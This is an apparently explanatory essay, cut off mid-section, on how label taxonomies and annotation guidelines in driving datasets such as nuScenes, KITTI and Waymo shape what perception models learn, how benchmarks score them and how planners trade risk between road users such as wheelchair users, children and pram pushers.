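# How Class Definitions in Driving Data Shape What a Perception Model Treats as Important

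## How driving data is labelled and scored

A perception model is the part of a self-driving car's software that uses sensor readings to work out what kinds of objects are around the car and where they are. Engineers train it on recordings in which people have marked the objects and sorted them into classes such as car, pedestrian or traffic cone. The class list (also called a label taxonomy or annotation ontology) contains the object types that annotators may assign. The annotation guideline is the written instructions for what to mark, how to mark it and which class to use. Together they determine which answers count as correct in both training and testing. If a list puts adults and children into one class, the labels don't train the model to tell them apart, and the test doesn't penalize it for confusing them. How closely test penalties match the harm that mistakes cause on the road is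 an open question.

A perception model passes its description of the street to a planner, the part of the system that chooses the car's path. Developing the model involves recording and labelling driving data, then training the model and scoring it. A delivery van, 5.1 metres long and parked at the kerb, can illustrate each step.

### From recording to label

A car fitted with sensors drives past a van. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a widely used public dataset from Boston and Singapore, was recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance to within about two centimetres. The cameras capture colour and texture. The lidar returns a sparse cloud of points that gives the van's position and shape much more accurately than an image can.

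Annotators label only keyframes, which Caesar and colleagues sampled twice a second, so a 20-second scene has about 40 of them. Software fills in some of the boxes between those that people draw. To label a van, an annotator places a cuboid around it, defined by seven numbers: three for its centre, three for its width, length and height, and one for the direction it faces. The annotator then picks a class, gives the van an identity that it keeps throughout the scene, and records attributes, such as whether it is parked or moving. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) explain in *nuScenes Revisited* that the class stays the same for the whole track, while position and attributes may change from frame to frame. They also discarded every box that contained no lidar or radar point, reasoning that the object was probably hidden or far away. A van that appeared only in the camera images would therefore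 have no label.

The correct class for a van depends on the dataset's class list. KITTI, a German dataset from 2012 that set the pattern for later ones, has separate classes for "Van", "Car" and "Truck", as the format description in Zenseact's *kitti_native_evaluation* shows. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, which labels a van as a "vehicle". The nuScenes list has cars and trucks but no vans, so annotators have to use the labelling guideline to decide which class a van belongs to.

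Boxes suit countable objects. For roads, vegetation and buildings, annotators label individual pixels of an image or individual points of a lidar scan, which takes far more labour and needs its own rules. In Cityscapes, a dataset of street images from 50 cities, annotators label anything visible through a car's windows as car and a house behind leaves as tree, according to the *Dataset Overview*. To save work when labelling points in nuScenes, Fong and colleagues started from the existing boxes. Points inside a van's box took the van's class, and people then corrected the doubtful ones, such as those where the wheels meet the road.

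### Who does the work

The company that builds a driving system often does not label the data, and it may not write the class list either. For nuScenes, the car-parts supplier Aptiv managed the recording. The annotation company Scale says it handled the data annotation, "including deciding on the taxonomy", writing instructions for labellers and managing quality checks. Fong and colleagues, some of whom work at the firm that now owns the dataset, report that annotation providers typically do not reveal how they check quality, and that Scale's checks for nuScenes were also undocumented. When their team rechecked every track, they found several missing annotations.

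In other projects, the customer writes the instructions in the annotation company's software. *Annotation Instructions*, a manual from the annotation company Kognic, lists what they contain: the classes, the drawing tool for each class, the properties to record (such as whether a car is parked), and a guideline document for finer points, such as leaving side mirrors out of the box. The software locks a version once annotators have used it in production, so any later change requires a new revision. A large dataset can therefore contain labels made under several versions of the rules.

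A growing share of labelling is automated. Kognic's tools can draw a cuboid with machine assistance or show the annotator a model's guess to correct. Waymo went further with its motion dataset, using a model trained on the human-labelled recordings to produce all the 3D boxes for more than 100,000 clips. By comparison, its perception dataset has 1,200 clips with high-quality lidar boxes. Companies automate labelling to save money. *STELLAR* (2026), a study of how 3D detectors improve with size, used more than 50 million driving examples for training and calls the cost of collecting and labelling driving data at massive scale "prohibitive". Automated labelling still depends on the class list, since a model trained on human labels reproduces the classes that people gave it.

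Most companies keep the class lists they use in production private. Waymo's public dataset has four classes for bounding boxes, 28 for pixels and 23 for lidar points, but Waymo states that the release is only a fraction of the data behind its driving system and does not reflect that system's full capabilities. Outsiders cannot tell from this dataset whether Waymo's cars distinguish a delivery van from a hatchback. Most of the evidence about class lists therefore comes from public datasets, and conclusions from them can be applied to commercial systems only with caution.

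### What training does with a label

Engineers first divide the recordings into training, validation and test sets. Sun and colleagues used 798 scenes for training, 202 for validation and 150 for testing. Engineers adjust the model's parameters using only the training scenes, and use the validation scenes to choose between versions of the model. The final score comes from the test scenes, whose labels competitors never see. Sun and colleagues took the test scenes from streets outside the training area so that a model could not score well by memorising places. All three sets use the same class list.

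The baseline detector, PointPillars, sorts the lidar points into a grid seen from above, with 512 by 512 cells, each 33 centimetres wide. At each cell it places template boxes of a typical size for the class, 4.73 metres long for vehicles. For each template it outputs a confidence that such an object is there and corrections to the box's position, size and heading. Software compares this output with the labels, computes a loss, which is a number that grows with the error, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower it.

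One part of the loss measures how badly the box fits, and the other concerns the class. In its simplest form, the class part equals −ln *p* where the labels place a vehicle and −ln(1 − *p*) where they don't, with *p* being the model's confidence that a vehicle is there. If the model is 90% confident about the parked van and the van is labelled, the loss at that spot is 0.11. If the annotator overlooked the van, or the guideline told annotators to skip it, the same output produces a loss of 2.30, about twenty times as much, and training pushes the model towards not reporting similar vans. Anything without a label counts as background, so a detector normally learns not to report it.

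Void is a third category, alongside labelled objects and background, for things that annotators mark but engineers leave out of the score. Cityscapes treats several of its classes this way, including caravans and trailers. In training, engineers can exclude void regions from the loss, so that the model isn't trained to treat them as either objects or background. The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) gives an example. Annotators did not label the individual bicycles inside a bicycle rack, and the scoring excluded racks, so the team deleted all lidar points inside racks before training PointPillars. Otherwise, dozens of visible bicycles would have counted as background. If engineers only drop a void class from the labels, the model is trained to treat its members as background.

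### Matching, precision and recall

Scoring a detector starts with matching its boxes to labelled objects. The older method measures overlap as intersection over union, which is the volume (or, in an image, the area) that two boxes share divided by the total they cover together. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* requires an overlap of 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists, and Sun and colleagues use the same thresholds for vehicles and pedestrians.

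These thresholds are stricter on small objects than they look. If a box is the right size but sits a distance *s* too far forward on an object of length *L*, the overlap is (*L* − *s*)/(*L* + *s*). For the 5.1-metre van, an error of 90 centimetres still gives 70%. For a pedestrian whose box is 90 centimetres long, an error of 30 centimetres reduces the overlap to 50%, which is the limit. Caesar and colleagues therefore match by the distance between centres on the ground, at four thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The choice of measure affects how detectors rank. In their comparison on bicycles, camera-based detectors scored zero when matched by overlap, because cameras judge distance poorly, but one came out ahead of the lidar-based detectors when matched by centre distance.

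A detection that matches a labelled object is a true positive (TP), and one that matches no object is a false positive (FP). A labelled object that no detection matches is a false negative (FN). Precision is the share of detections that are correct, TP/(TP + FP). Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found, TP/(TP + FN). Pixel labels have no boxes to match, and the KITTI segmentation benchmark uses TP/(TP + FP + FN), counted in pixels.

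### Average precision

Precision and recall pull against each other. A detector that reports only what it is sure of has high precision and low recall, and a lower confidence threshold reverses this. Average precision covers all thresholds at once. Sun and colleagues define it, on a scale of 0 to 100, as

$$AP = 100 \int_0^1 \max\{p(r') \mid r' \geq r\}\, dr$$

where *p*(*r*) is the precision at recall *r*. In words, it is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after replacing the precision at each point by the best one available at that recall or higher.

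Take a test scene with four labelled vehicles, one of them the van, and a detector that reports five. Ranked by confidence they are:

| Rank | Detection | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a car | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | the van | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | nothing there | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | a car | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | nothing there | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The detector never finds the fourth vehicle, so its recall stops at 0.75. The best precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and zero beyond that. Average precision is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.6875, or about 69 out of 100.

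Changing only the rule for vans lowers the score, even though the detector's output stays the same. If the van is void and the software ignores any detection on it, three labelled vehicles and four detections remain, and the score falls to 56. If the software removes the van's label but still counts the detection, the detection becomes a false positive and the score is 50.

A single scoring program can excuse confusion between some classes and penalize it between others. In *evaluate_object.cpp*, a GitHub user's adapted copy of the KITTI scoring code, vans are a "neighboring class" of cars. When the program scores the car class, it gives neither credit nor penalty for reporting a van as a car, and no penalty for missing a van. Trucks are not a neighboring class, so a truck reported as a car counts as a false positive. Someone chose to excuse mistaking a van for a car but not mistaking a truck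 for one.

### The mean over classes

The headline figure for a detector is usually the mean of its average precision over all scored classes. Caesar and colleagues average over their distance thresholds as well:

$$mAP = \frac{1}{|C||D|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{d \in D} AP_{c,d}$$

Here *C* is the set of classes and *D* is the set of thresholds. The formula has no term for frequency or danger. Every scored object within a class counts equally, whether it is in the car's path or far off to the side. Each class contributes a tenth of the total because the benchmark scores ten classes, even though the most common class in nuScenes has about 10,000 times as many labels as the rarest.

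A mean score can also hide large differences between classes. In the nuScenes supplement, PointPillars has a mean of 30.5 and MonoDIS, a detector that uses only cameras, has 30.4. PointPillars scores higher on cars, with 68.4 to MonoDIS's 47.8, but it misses almost every bicycle, scoring 1.1 to MonoDIS's 24.5. These results are from 2019, and the winner of that year's challenge already reached a mean of 52.8, but averaging can still hide such differences.

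Average precision does not depend on whether a van is parked. Caesar and colleagues include this attribute in a broader measure, the nuScenes detection score. Half of that score is the mean average precision, and the other half combines five kinds of error on matched objects: position, size, heading, speed and attributes, so attributes make up a tenth of the total. Their PointPillars baseline gave every object the most common attribute for its class in the training data rather than predicting one. Its attribute error on cars was 0.36, meaning that this guess was right for roughly two cars in three.

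### What the planner does with the output

For the planner, the attribute can matter more than the exact outline. The car can pull out and pass a van classified as parked, but it may do better to wait behind one classified as stopped in traffic. A planner that treats a waiting van as parked may pull out just as the van sets off, while one that treats every parked van as about to move will brake unnecessarily. If the van is missing from perception's list of objects, a planner that relies on that list will not account for it.

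Since 2020 the nuScenes benchmark has also included planning KL-divergence, which measures how much a detector's errors would change a planner's decisions. As Fong and colleagues describe it, the planner receives the detector's output and then the human labels for the same scene, and the score grows with the difference between the two resulting plans. An error that leaves the plan unchanged adds little to the score, whatever the object's class. A perfect score is zero, which means the planner would drive the same way with either input.

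## In what sense a class list states values

A class list is a set of nouns. It contains no sentence about whose safety matters most, and the people who wrote it may never have discussed the question. The argument that it states values all the same has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training improves a model only at the distinctions that the labels draw.
2. The street scene does not dictate which distinctions to draw.
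3. The planner acts on the classes it receives.
4. The choice of classes therefore helps to settle how the car trades risk between road users.

The argument concerns the effects of a class list, which can disadvantage some road users even if the list's author only wanted to keep labelling cheap. The list is also only one influence on risk, along with the sensors, the choice of recordings and the planner.

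### Which distinctions lower the loss

With several classes, and with void and background included, a simplified version of the class part of the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i} w(g(k_i)) \, \ln p_\theta(g(k_i) \mid x_i)$$

Here *k*ᵢ is the real kind of object *i*, such as a child, an adult or a mattress that has fallen off a lorry, and *x*ᵢ is what the sensors recorded. The function *g* represents the class list and the guideline together, and maps each kind to a training target, which is one of the classes, void or background. The model, with parameters *θ*, assigns confidence *p* to that target, and the engineers give the target weight *w*.

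The formula depends on an object's real kind only through *g*. If *g* maps children and adults to the same class, "pedestrian", a model that assigns probability 1 to that class for both has zero loss, even if it can't tell children from adults.

Suppose the class list separates children from adults, and the two are equally common. A model that can't tell them apart can do no better than give each class 50%, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per pedestrian. Learning the difference would remove that loss, so training pushes the model to learn it. If only 5% of pedestrians are children, the model's best guess is 5% child and 95% adult, and the average loss is about 0.20. Learning the difference now reduces the loss by less than a third as much, although a collision is just as dangerous for a child. Engineers can compensate by giving the rare class a larger weight, but then they have to decide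 how much larger.

If engineers exclude a void kind from training, its *w* is zero, and how the model handles such an object depends on how closely the object resembles things in the other classes. This can affect people as well as objects. For example, nuScenes has a class for wheelchair users, but its detection benchmark leaves them out of the score.

Training treats unlabelled objects as background, so a model's confidence in detecting a kind of object depends on how consistently annotators label it. If annotators mark only half the objects of some kind, and nothing in the sensor data shows which half, a model that fits the labels perfectly will report all of them with 50% confidence. If the guideline tells annotators to skip that kind altogether, the confidence that best fits the labels is zero.

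The first premise needs a qualification, because annotators label objects with boxes as well as classes, and a child's box is shorter than an adult's. A model that predicts box height well gives the planner a rough way to tell children from adults, even with a single pedestrian class. A network may also form internal features that differ between children and adults because it has to recognize both. The premise holds for distinctions that no label records as a class, dimension or attribute, because training does not directly teach the model to output them.

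### Why the scene does not settle the list

Any scene fits many true descriptions. A parked delivery van is a commercial vehicle, a solid object that a car can't drive through, and something that hides pedestrians about to step out. Each description groups the van with different things. The first groups it with lorries, and the last groups it with hedges and bus shelters.

The standard account of how people choose between such groupings is Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classification systems from disease codes to the racial categories of apartheid. They define a classification system as a set of boxes that people put things into so they can do some kind of work. An ideal system would sort by consistent principles, have categories that do not overlap, and cover everything in its domain. Bowker and Star found no working system that met these requirements and doubt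 that any could.

Bowker and Star's main example is the International Classification of Diseases, which health authorities use to record causes of death. The original version listed about 200 diseases because that was all that fit on the large census sheets then in use. A 1948 version divided deaths caused by animals into venomous and non-venomous, and gave only dogs and rats their own categories. Nothing about the human body required the 200-disease limit or these animal categories. Bowker and Star also describe a health insurer's coding system. Doctors wanted many narrow categories so that they could bill for each procedure separately, while data-entry staff and hospital administrators wanted fewer, broader ones for efficiency. People outside the company saw only the forms and the codebook.

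Things that fit no category go into a residual one, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified". In the disease classification, "not elsewhere classified" appears throughout, but never at the top level, so a doctor who can't name the exact disease can still record which group it belongs to. In a detector, the residual category is background, and it is at the top level. A fallen mattress that matches no class therefore has the same training target as empty road, instead of being labeled "obstacle, not elsewhere classified".

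In *Residual Categories* (2010), Star quotes a rule from a classification of occupations in Australia and New Zealand that makes an occupation residual if too few people hold it. Star points out that "Prime Minister" is residual under this rule, and a similar rule for diseases would make rare cases of bubonic plague residual. A team that drops classes from a driving benchmark because they have few examples applies the same kind of rule. This makes statistical sense, since nobody can measure average precision reliably from a handful of objects, but it selects objects by how often they appear, and a rare object can be the most important one.

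Bowker and Star call classification a kind of infrastructure. People build on it and stop noticing it until it fails, and it becomes hard to change because so much else depends on it. The same is true of driving datasets. Once researchers have published years of scores on ten classes, a new list makes old and new scores hard to compare, and somebody has to relabel the recordings. Bowker and Star also describe what they call convergence. If doctors record and treat only the physical signs of illness, their records will support the view that all illness is physical. A class list can confirm itself similarly when it determines both what a model is trained on and what counts in its test.

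These cases come from archives and paperwork, and they don't prove anything about lidar boxes. KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo's public dataset provide more direct evidence for driving, since they classify vans differently and none of the classifications is factually wrong.

### What annotators do without a list

If scenes determined their own categories, annotators without a class list would be able to produce one by looking. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes a team that tried. The researchers did fieldwork in mid-2019 at two annotation companies, one in Buenos Aires with about 200 data workers and one in Sofia with about 60 freelancers. Both recruit from poor or vulnerable groups, and the Sofia company works only with refugees and migrants from the Middle East. The researchers observed projects, sometimes taking part in the work, and did 24 interviews.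 They also spoke to managers at annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India and to staff at a computer vision company in Berlin.

In Buenos Aires, a potential client asked several companies to count and classify the vehicles in video from a petrol station, and planned to hire the best team. Unusually, the client supplied no classes. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst started on the first hour of video. They began by counting everything, and some soon lost track. The team leader then proposed settling the categories first, so that each annotator could count just one category. They quickly agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. As they worked, they added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks. They also ran into questions they couldn't settle by watching the video, such as whether an SUV is a car and whether ambulances and police cars need classes of their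 own.

The team tried to answer these questions by imagining the client, and the quality analyst described guessing what the client would value most. Miceli and her colleagues contrast the team's question, "what would the client want?", with the question of what the data contained. The team also considered cost. Assigning one annotator to each category was fast but left nobody to check the counts, and the analyst expected the client to refuse to pay for cross-checking.

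Most projects came with instructions, and annotators rarely noticed that these involved choices. On one project in Sofia, annotators had to sort faces by sex, age group and seven ethnic categories. An annotator who also managed the project called it easy and said nobody had asked him any questions about it. When annotators at either company did have doubts, they seldom settled them among themselves. They usually passed them to a reviewer, who passed them to a manager and finally to the client. A reviewer in Buenos Aires recalled being certain of one interpretation until the client rejected it, and concluded, "I had been wrong all along." When asked what quality meant, informants at both companies said, in different words, that it meant doing what the client expects.

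The study has clear limits. Miceli and her colleagues chose companies with visible hierarchies partly because they expected to see power exercised there. Many of the annotators in Sofia spoke limited English, so their answers were short, and none of the three projects described in detail was for a self-driving car. The study still weakens the common inference that categories are simply there in the images when annotators agree on the labels and find them obvious. At these companies, instructions, meetings to align interpretations and corrections from above also produced agreement.

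Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, argue more generally that "ground truth", the engineers' term for the correct labels, is a human construct, and that the values of those who order the labels reach annotators through the task instructions. They are mainly concerned with social categories such as race, which people may adopt, resist and change. That part of their argument doesn't apply to traffic cones, which aren't affected by how they are labelled. But annotators of driving data receive instructions in the same way, and they too seldom have a say in them.

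### Labels that describe and labels that judge

Annotators respond to more than the wording of a class. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people label the same objects differently when describing them than when judging whether the objects break a rule.

The researchers invented four rules: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule named three factual features, such as high sugar content for meals, and an object broke the rule if it had any of them. For each rule, they collected 2,000 images or short texts. In the descriptive condition, 20 people per object said which features were present, without knowing about the rule, and the researchers worked out from their answers whether the object broke the rule. In the normative condition, 20 other people read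 the rule and said directly whether the object broke it.

The descriptive labels produced more violations in all four settings, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Looked at individually, 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals differed significantly between the two conditions. Vague words alone don't explain the gap, because if they did, people would call a dog "large" equally often in both conditions. Nor does missing context, since the gap remained when the researchers told a third group of labellers what the setting was.

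Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on new objects with normative labels. The models trained on descriptions were less accurate and more often reported violations where people had found none. The average loss of accuracy matched the loss from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a much larger model.

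One explanation they offer is that the labellers considered some mistakes worse than others. Calling a medium-sized dog large is a factual error, but declaring that it breaks the housing rules could harm its owner, so the labellers favoured the owner when in doubt. If this is right, they were applying a decision threshold without being asked to, and the models learned it from the labels.

All the labellers came from the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, and none of them labelled a street. The result is still relevant to driving because some classes mix description with judgement. Guideline writers can ask labellers whether an object on the road is debris, or whether a car could safely drive over it. The experiment gives reason to doubt that both questions would get the same answers, but it doesn't show how the answers would differ. Labellers may hesitate to report a violation when they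 think about the accused dog owner, but the thought of a crash may make them quick to report an obstacle.

### One threshold for two kinds

The third premise takes the argument from labels to driving. Suppose that a planner has to decide whether to brake for something that may be in its path, and that perception reports it with probability *p*. Braking for nothing has a cost *C*_false, such as the risk that the car behind runs into the back of this one. Driving on when the object is real has a cost *C*_missed. The expected cost of braking is (1 − *p*)*C*_false, and the expected cost of driving on is *pC*_missed. Braking is the better choice once *p* reaches

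$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

This is a special case of a rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), with the cost of correct decisions set to zero. Elkan shows that for any decision between two options, all the costs can be reduced to this one number.

Suppose a class list puts prams and shopping trolleys in a single class for things that people push. Suppose also that the penalty is 1 for a false brake, 99 for a missed pram and 4 for a missed trolley. These numbers are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on their exact size. The car should brake for a pram when the chance that one is there reaches 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. For a trolley, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

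A planner that receives only "pushed object, probability *p*" can't use both thresholds. If a tenth of pushed objects are prams, the average loss from a miss is 0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.5, and the threshold with the lowest average loss is 1/14.5, or about 0.07. If the perception model reports a pushed object with 5% probability where the only candidate is a pram, the car drives on, at an expected loss of 4.95, when braking would have had an expected loss of 0.95. If it reports a pushed object with 10% probability where the only candidate is a trolley, the car brakes, at an expected loss of 0.9, when driving on would have had an expected loss of 0.4.

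A cautious engineer could set the threshold for the whole class at 0.01. This protects prams, but the car then brakes for every faint sign of a trolley, which puts the people in the cars behind at greater risk. The engineer still chooses the threshold, but can't be cautious about prams without also being cautious about trolleys, because the class list puts both in the same class.

The example assumes a planner that treats objects according to their class, but real planners also receive position, speed and size. They may receive other estimates too, such as the damage score that Waymo's software has assigned to objects. A planner that brakes for anything solid in its path would treat prams and trolleys alike under any class list. The third premise is therefore a matter of degree. The list matters more when the planner's behaviour depends heavily on class and its other inputs do little to distinguish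 between the objects. Companies rarely publish enough about their planners for outsiders to tell how much the list matters in a particular car.

### Whether the planner can supply the values

An engineer might object that perception should report what is there and the planner should decide what matters. Elkan's advice supports this division of labour. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs of errors afterwards to the model's probabilities. Engineers can instead build those costs into training by changing the proportion of examples. In theory, keeping only one negative example in 99 makes a model that normally decides at 0.5 decide at 0.01. But Elkan argues that for the standard methods of the time, changing the proportions had little effect on what the model learned.

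This is good advice, and its advantage in driving goes beyond accuracy, because people can inspect, debate and change explicit costs in the planner without relabelling anything. But it works only for classes that exist. Elkan's costs form a table with a row for each predicted class and a column for each true one, so if prams are labelled only as "pushed object", the planner has no separate entry for the cost of missing a pram.

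Object types that annotators skip are a harder problem. The planner multiplies the penalty for missing an object by the probability that it is there. When training has treated a type as background, that probability is close to zero, so even a very high penalty has little effect. With a penalty of 99 and a reported probability of 0.001, the expected penalty for driving on is about 0.1, and the car doesn't brake.

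Elkan does allow costs to vary within a class. In the paper's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment. A planner can similarly treat a heavy or fast object as more dangerous than a light or slow one. This answers the objection to merged classes where the harm varies with a measured quantity. It doesn't help much with a pram and a trolley, which are similar in size and move at walking pace.

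So the engineer is right that the planner should weigh costs. The class list still limits which costs the planner can apply, and someone has to choose the list before the planner can weigh anything.

### Whether classes follow physical kinds

Another reply is that a good class list only records divisions that already exist in the world. Bicycles differ from lorries in mass, shape and movement, and a list that separates them reflects those differences, regardless of what anyone values.

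Ludwig (2015), in *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal*, examines the same idea in biology, where it should be strongest. Suppose a zoo has Bengal tigers and Sumatran tigers. One widely used definition puts two populations in the same species if they can produce fertile offspring together, so the zoo has one species of tiger. Another defines a species as the smallest group of organisms that biologists can tell apart and that shares a pattern of descent, so the zoo has two.

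Both definitions pick out real clusters of properties, and each is useful for some purposes, so Ludwig doesn't conclude that species are arbitrary. The definition based on offspring separates mosquitoes that look alike, which helps explain where malaria occurred in Europe, but it is no use for organisms that reproduce asexually. There is more than one real grouping, and researchers choose between them according to what they want to explain. Ludwig also argues that these choices often depend on values other than the pursuit of knowledge.

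Real similarities among road users also support several groupings. Cyclists lack a metal shell, as pedestrians do, but their speed and position on the road resemble those of moped riders. A list meant to predict movement would put cyclists with moped riders, while one meant to predict injury might put them with pedestrians. Physical facts limit both lists. Grouping cyclists with bridges would make no sense, and a sensor cannot separate objects that produce identical readings, however the list defines them. Within those limits, the list's purpose determines the grouping, and a purpose such as preventing injury is a value.

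Philosophers still disagree about how far values may enter science. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, reports a near consensus among those who work on science and values that the ideal of value-free science is untenable, though one that is far from complete. The argument about class lists doesn't depend on resolving this disagreement, because the ideal, as Ludwig describes it, concerns the evaluation and justification of scientific theories, whereas a class list is part of a product that people build for a purpose. Someone who thinks values should never influence whether a theory counts as true can still accept that they influence which objects a car should tell apart.

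### Whether the word "value" becomes empty

Bowker and Star write that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another", and that this is inescapable. But if choosing categories always involves values, so does choosing a thermometer scale, and calling a class list a statement of values tells us very little about it. Taken this broadly, the claim doesn't distinguish a list that leaves out wheelchair users from one that doesn't separate saloons from hatchbacks.

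A narrower definition avoids the problem. A value specification is a rule that fixes which differences between outcomes count, and how much, when people train or judge a system. A choice of temperature scale is not a value specification, because converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes no decision. For a class list, the threshold formula measures how much merging two classes matters. If the penalty for missing one kind of object is 99 and the penalty for missing another is 90, the thresholds are 0.010 and 0.011, and merging the two makes almost no difference to how the car should drive. If the penalties are 99 and 4, the thresholds differ by a factor of twenty.

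This makes the question one of degree, and partly one of fact. Whether a merged class matters depends on how the planner uses it, how often perception is unsure, and how serious the errors would be. Measurement alone can't settle how serious an error is, because two people can agree on every crash statistic and still disagree about how much extra risk the passengers behind should bear to protect a child in a pram.

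### Reward functions, cost functions and bias

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number for each result, and is trained to make the total as large as possible. The reward function, which assigns those numbers, is a value specification because it ranks outcomes directly. A class list doesn't rank anything, so two companies could use the same list and reward opposite driving styles, one penalizing delay and the other penalizing hard braking. But if the reward depends on which classes are involved in an event, it can't reflect differences that the classes omit.

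A planner's cost function assigns a number to each path the car might take by adding up penalties for things like passing too close to a person, braking hard or arriving late. The 1, 99 and 4 in the pram example are costs of this kind. Engineers can rewrite a cost function in an afternoon. To add a class, they must also revise the guideline, pay for new labels and retrain the model, so a choice in the class list tends to last longer.

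Statistical bias is a systematic difference between an estimate and the true quantity. If objects that a detector reports with 30% confidence turn out to be pedestrians 40% of the time, its confidence is biased downwards, and a planner that relies on it will brake too late. More data or a correction to the output can fix that, because the estimate can be compared with a right answer. For class labels, the class list and the labelling guideline define the right answer. If they put prams and trolleys in one class of pushed objects, a detector can report that class with exactly the right confidence, and so have no bias, while the planner still cannot tell a pram from a trolley.

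## Merging, splitting and leaving out classes

Driving datasets handle ambulances differently. *Argoverse* (2019) defines its emergency class as vehicles that gain right of way when their lights and sirens are on. *Mixed Signals* (Luo, Dao and colleagues, 2025), which uses data recorded at one intersection in Sydney, also has an emergency class but combines it with cars, buses and trailers into a single "vehicle" class before scoring. The nuScenes annotators labelled ambulances too, but Caesar and colleagues left them out of the score.

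A team turns the kinds of object on a street into benchmark classes by splitting, merging and leaving out. Splitting gives two kinds separate classes, merging gives them the same class, and leaving out gives a kind no class, so it becomes void or background. The team can do any of these before annotation starts or afterwards, when it prepares the labels for training and scoring.

The timing of a merge matters because it is easy to undo only if the finer labels exist. If annotators recorded children separately from adults, an engineer can merge the two by editing one line of a mapping, and anyone can reverse the edit. If annotators had only a pedestrian class, someone has to go through the recordings again to find the children. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) compares datasets by how many classes annotators used and how many the benchmark scores. In nuScenes, annotators used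 23 classes and the benchmark scores 10, while in Waymo's dataset both numbers are four. Waymo's dataset looks more inclusive by this measure only because its classes were merged before annotation.

Users of a dataset can merge its classes again. The *Waymo Open Dataset* page in the py123d toolkit's documentation describes a function that converts Waymo's box classes into the toolkit's default list.

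A team can also record a distinction without making it a class. nuScenes has no class for cyclists. Its annotators label the bicycle or motorcycle and add an attribute for whether someone is riding it. The data card *NuScenes Dataset* lists 7,331 boxes with a rider and 17,345 without. Cityscapes annotators instead give one cyclist two labels, "rider" for the person and "bicycle" for the machine.

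### From 23 classes to ten, and then to seven

The table shows what Caesar and colleagues did with 17 of the 23 annotated classes. The box counts come from the data card and add up to about 1.17 million of the dataset's 1.4 million boxes.

| Annotated class | Boxes | Detection | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | pedestrian | pedestrian |
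| Child | 2,066 | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| Police officer | 727 | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | void | void |
| Wheelchair | 503 | void | void |
| Personal mobility | 395 | void | void |
| Pushable or pullable object | 24,605 | void | void |
| Debris | 3,016 | void | void |
| Animal | 787 | void | void |
| Police vehicle | 638 | void | void |
| Ambulance | 49 | void | void |
| Rigid bus | 14,501 | bus | bus |
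| Bendy bus | 1,820 | bus | bus |
| Barrier | 152,087 | barrier | void |
| Traffic cone | 97,959 | traffic cone | void |
| Construction vehicle | 14,671 | construction vehicle | void |

Of the other six, cars, trucks, trailers, motorcycles and bicycles keep their own classes throughout, and bicycle racks are void.

Some classes had only a handful of annotations, so Caesar and colleagues merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000. For tracking, where software has to follow each object over time, they also dropped three classes whose members mostly stay still. These three include barriers and cones, which are among the most common objects in the dataset, so frequency was not the reason for dropping them.

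The cut-off alone doesn't produce this table. Children, police officers and bendy buses all fall below 10,000 boxes, but they remain in the score because the team merged each with a common class before applying the cut-off. Wheelchair users are about as rare as police officers, with 503 boxes to 727, and the dataset's hierarchy puts both in the same group, as "human.pedestrian.wheelchair" and "human.pedestrian.police_officer". The team judged police officers similar enough to other pedestrians to merge, and did not merge wheelchair users. As a result, the score includes even rare classes of people on foot but excludes people in wheelchairs or on scooters.

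Nothing in the supplement suggests that anyone intended this. It follows from how the team interpreted "similar", which can mean many things. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) explains that CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, lets pedestrians and traffic cones share part of its network because both are tall and thin. The nuScenes mapping grouped police officers with children, although drivers should obey police officers and be wary around children.

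The cut-off also doesn't explain why pushable and pullable objects are void. With 24,605 boxes, they outnumber buses, bicycles, motorcycles and construction vehicles, all of which the benchmark scores. Ma and colleagues note that the class covers shopping carts, dollies, luggage and rubbish bins. That variety might be a reason to leave the class out, since such different objects share few visual features for a detector to learn, but it isn't the reason Caesar and colleagues give.

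As with the bicycle racks, engineers decide how the void label affects training. When Cordts, Omran and colleagues (2016) trained models for *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, void pixels did not affect the model's parameters. Caesar and colleagues mention no step like the one they took for racks to handle wheelchairs or strollers, and without one a wheelchair user counts as background.

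### The case for a minimum count

A benchmark exists to compare detectors, and a class with few examples compares them badly. If a detector finds a share *r* of *n* independent objects, the standard error of that share is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

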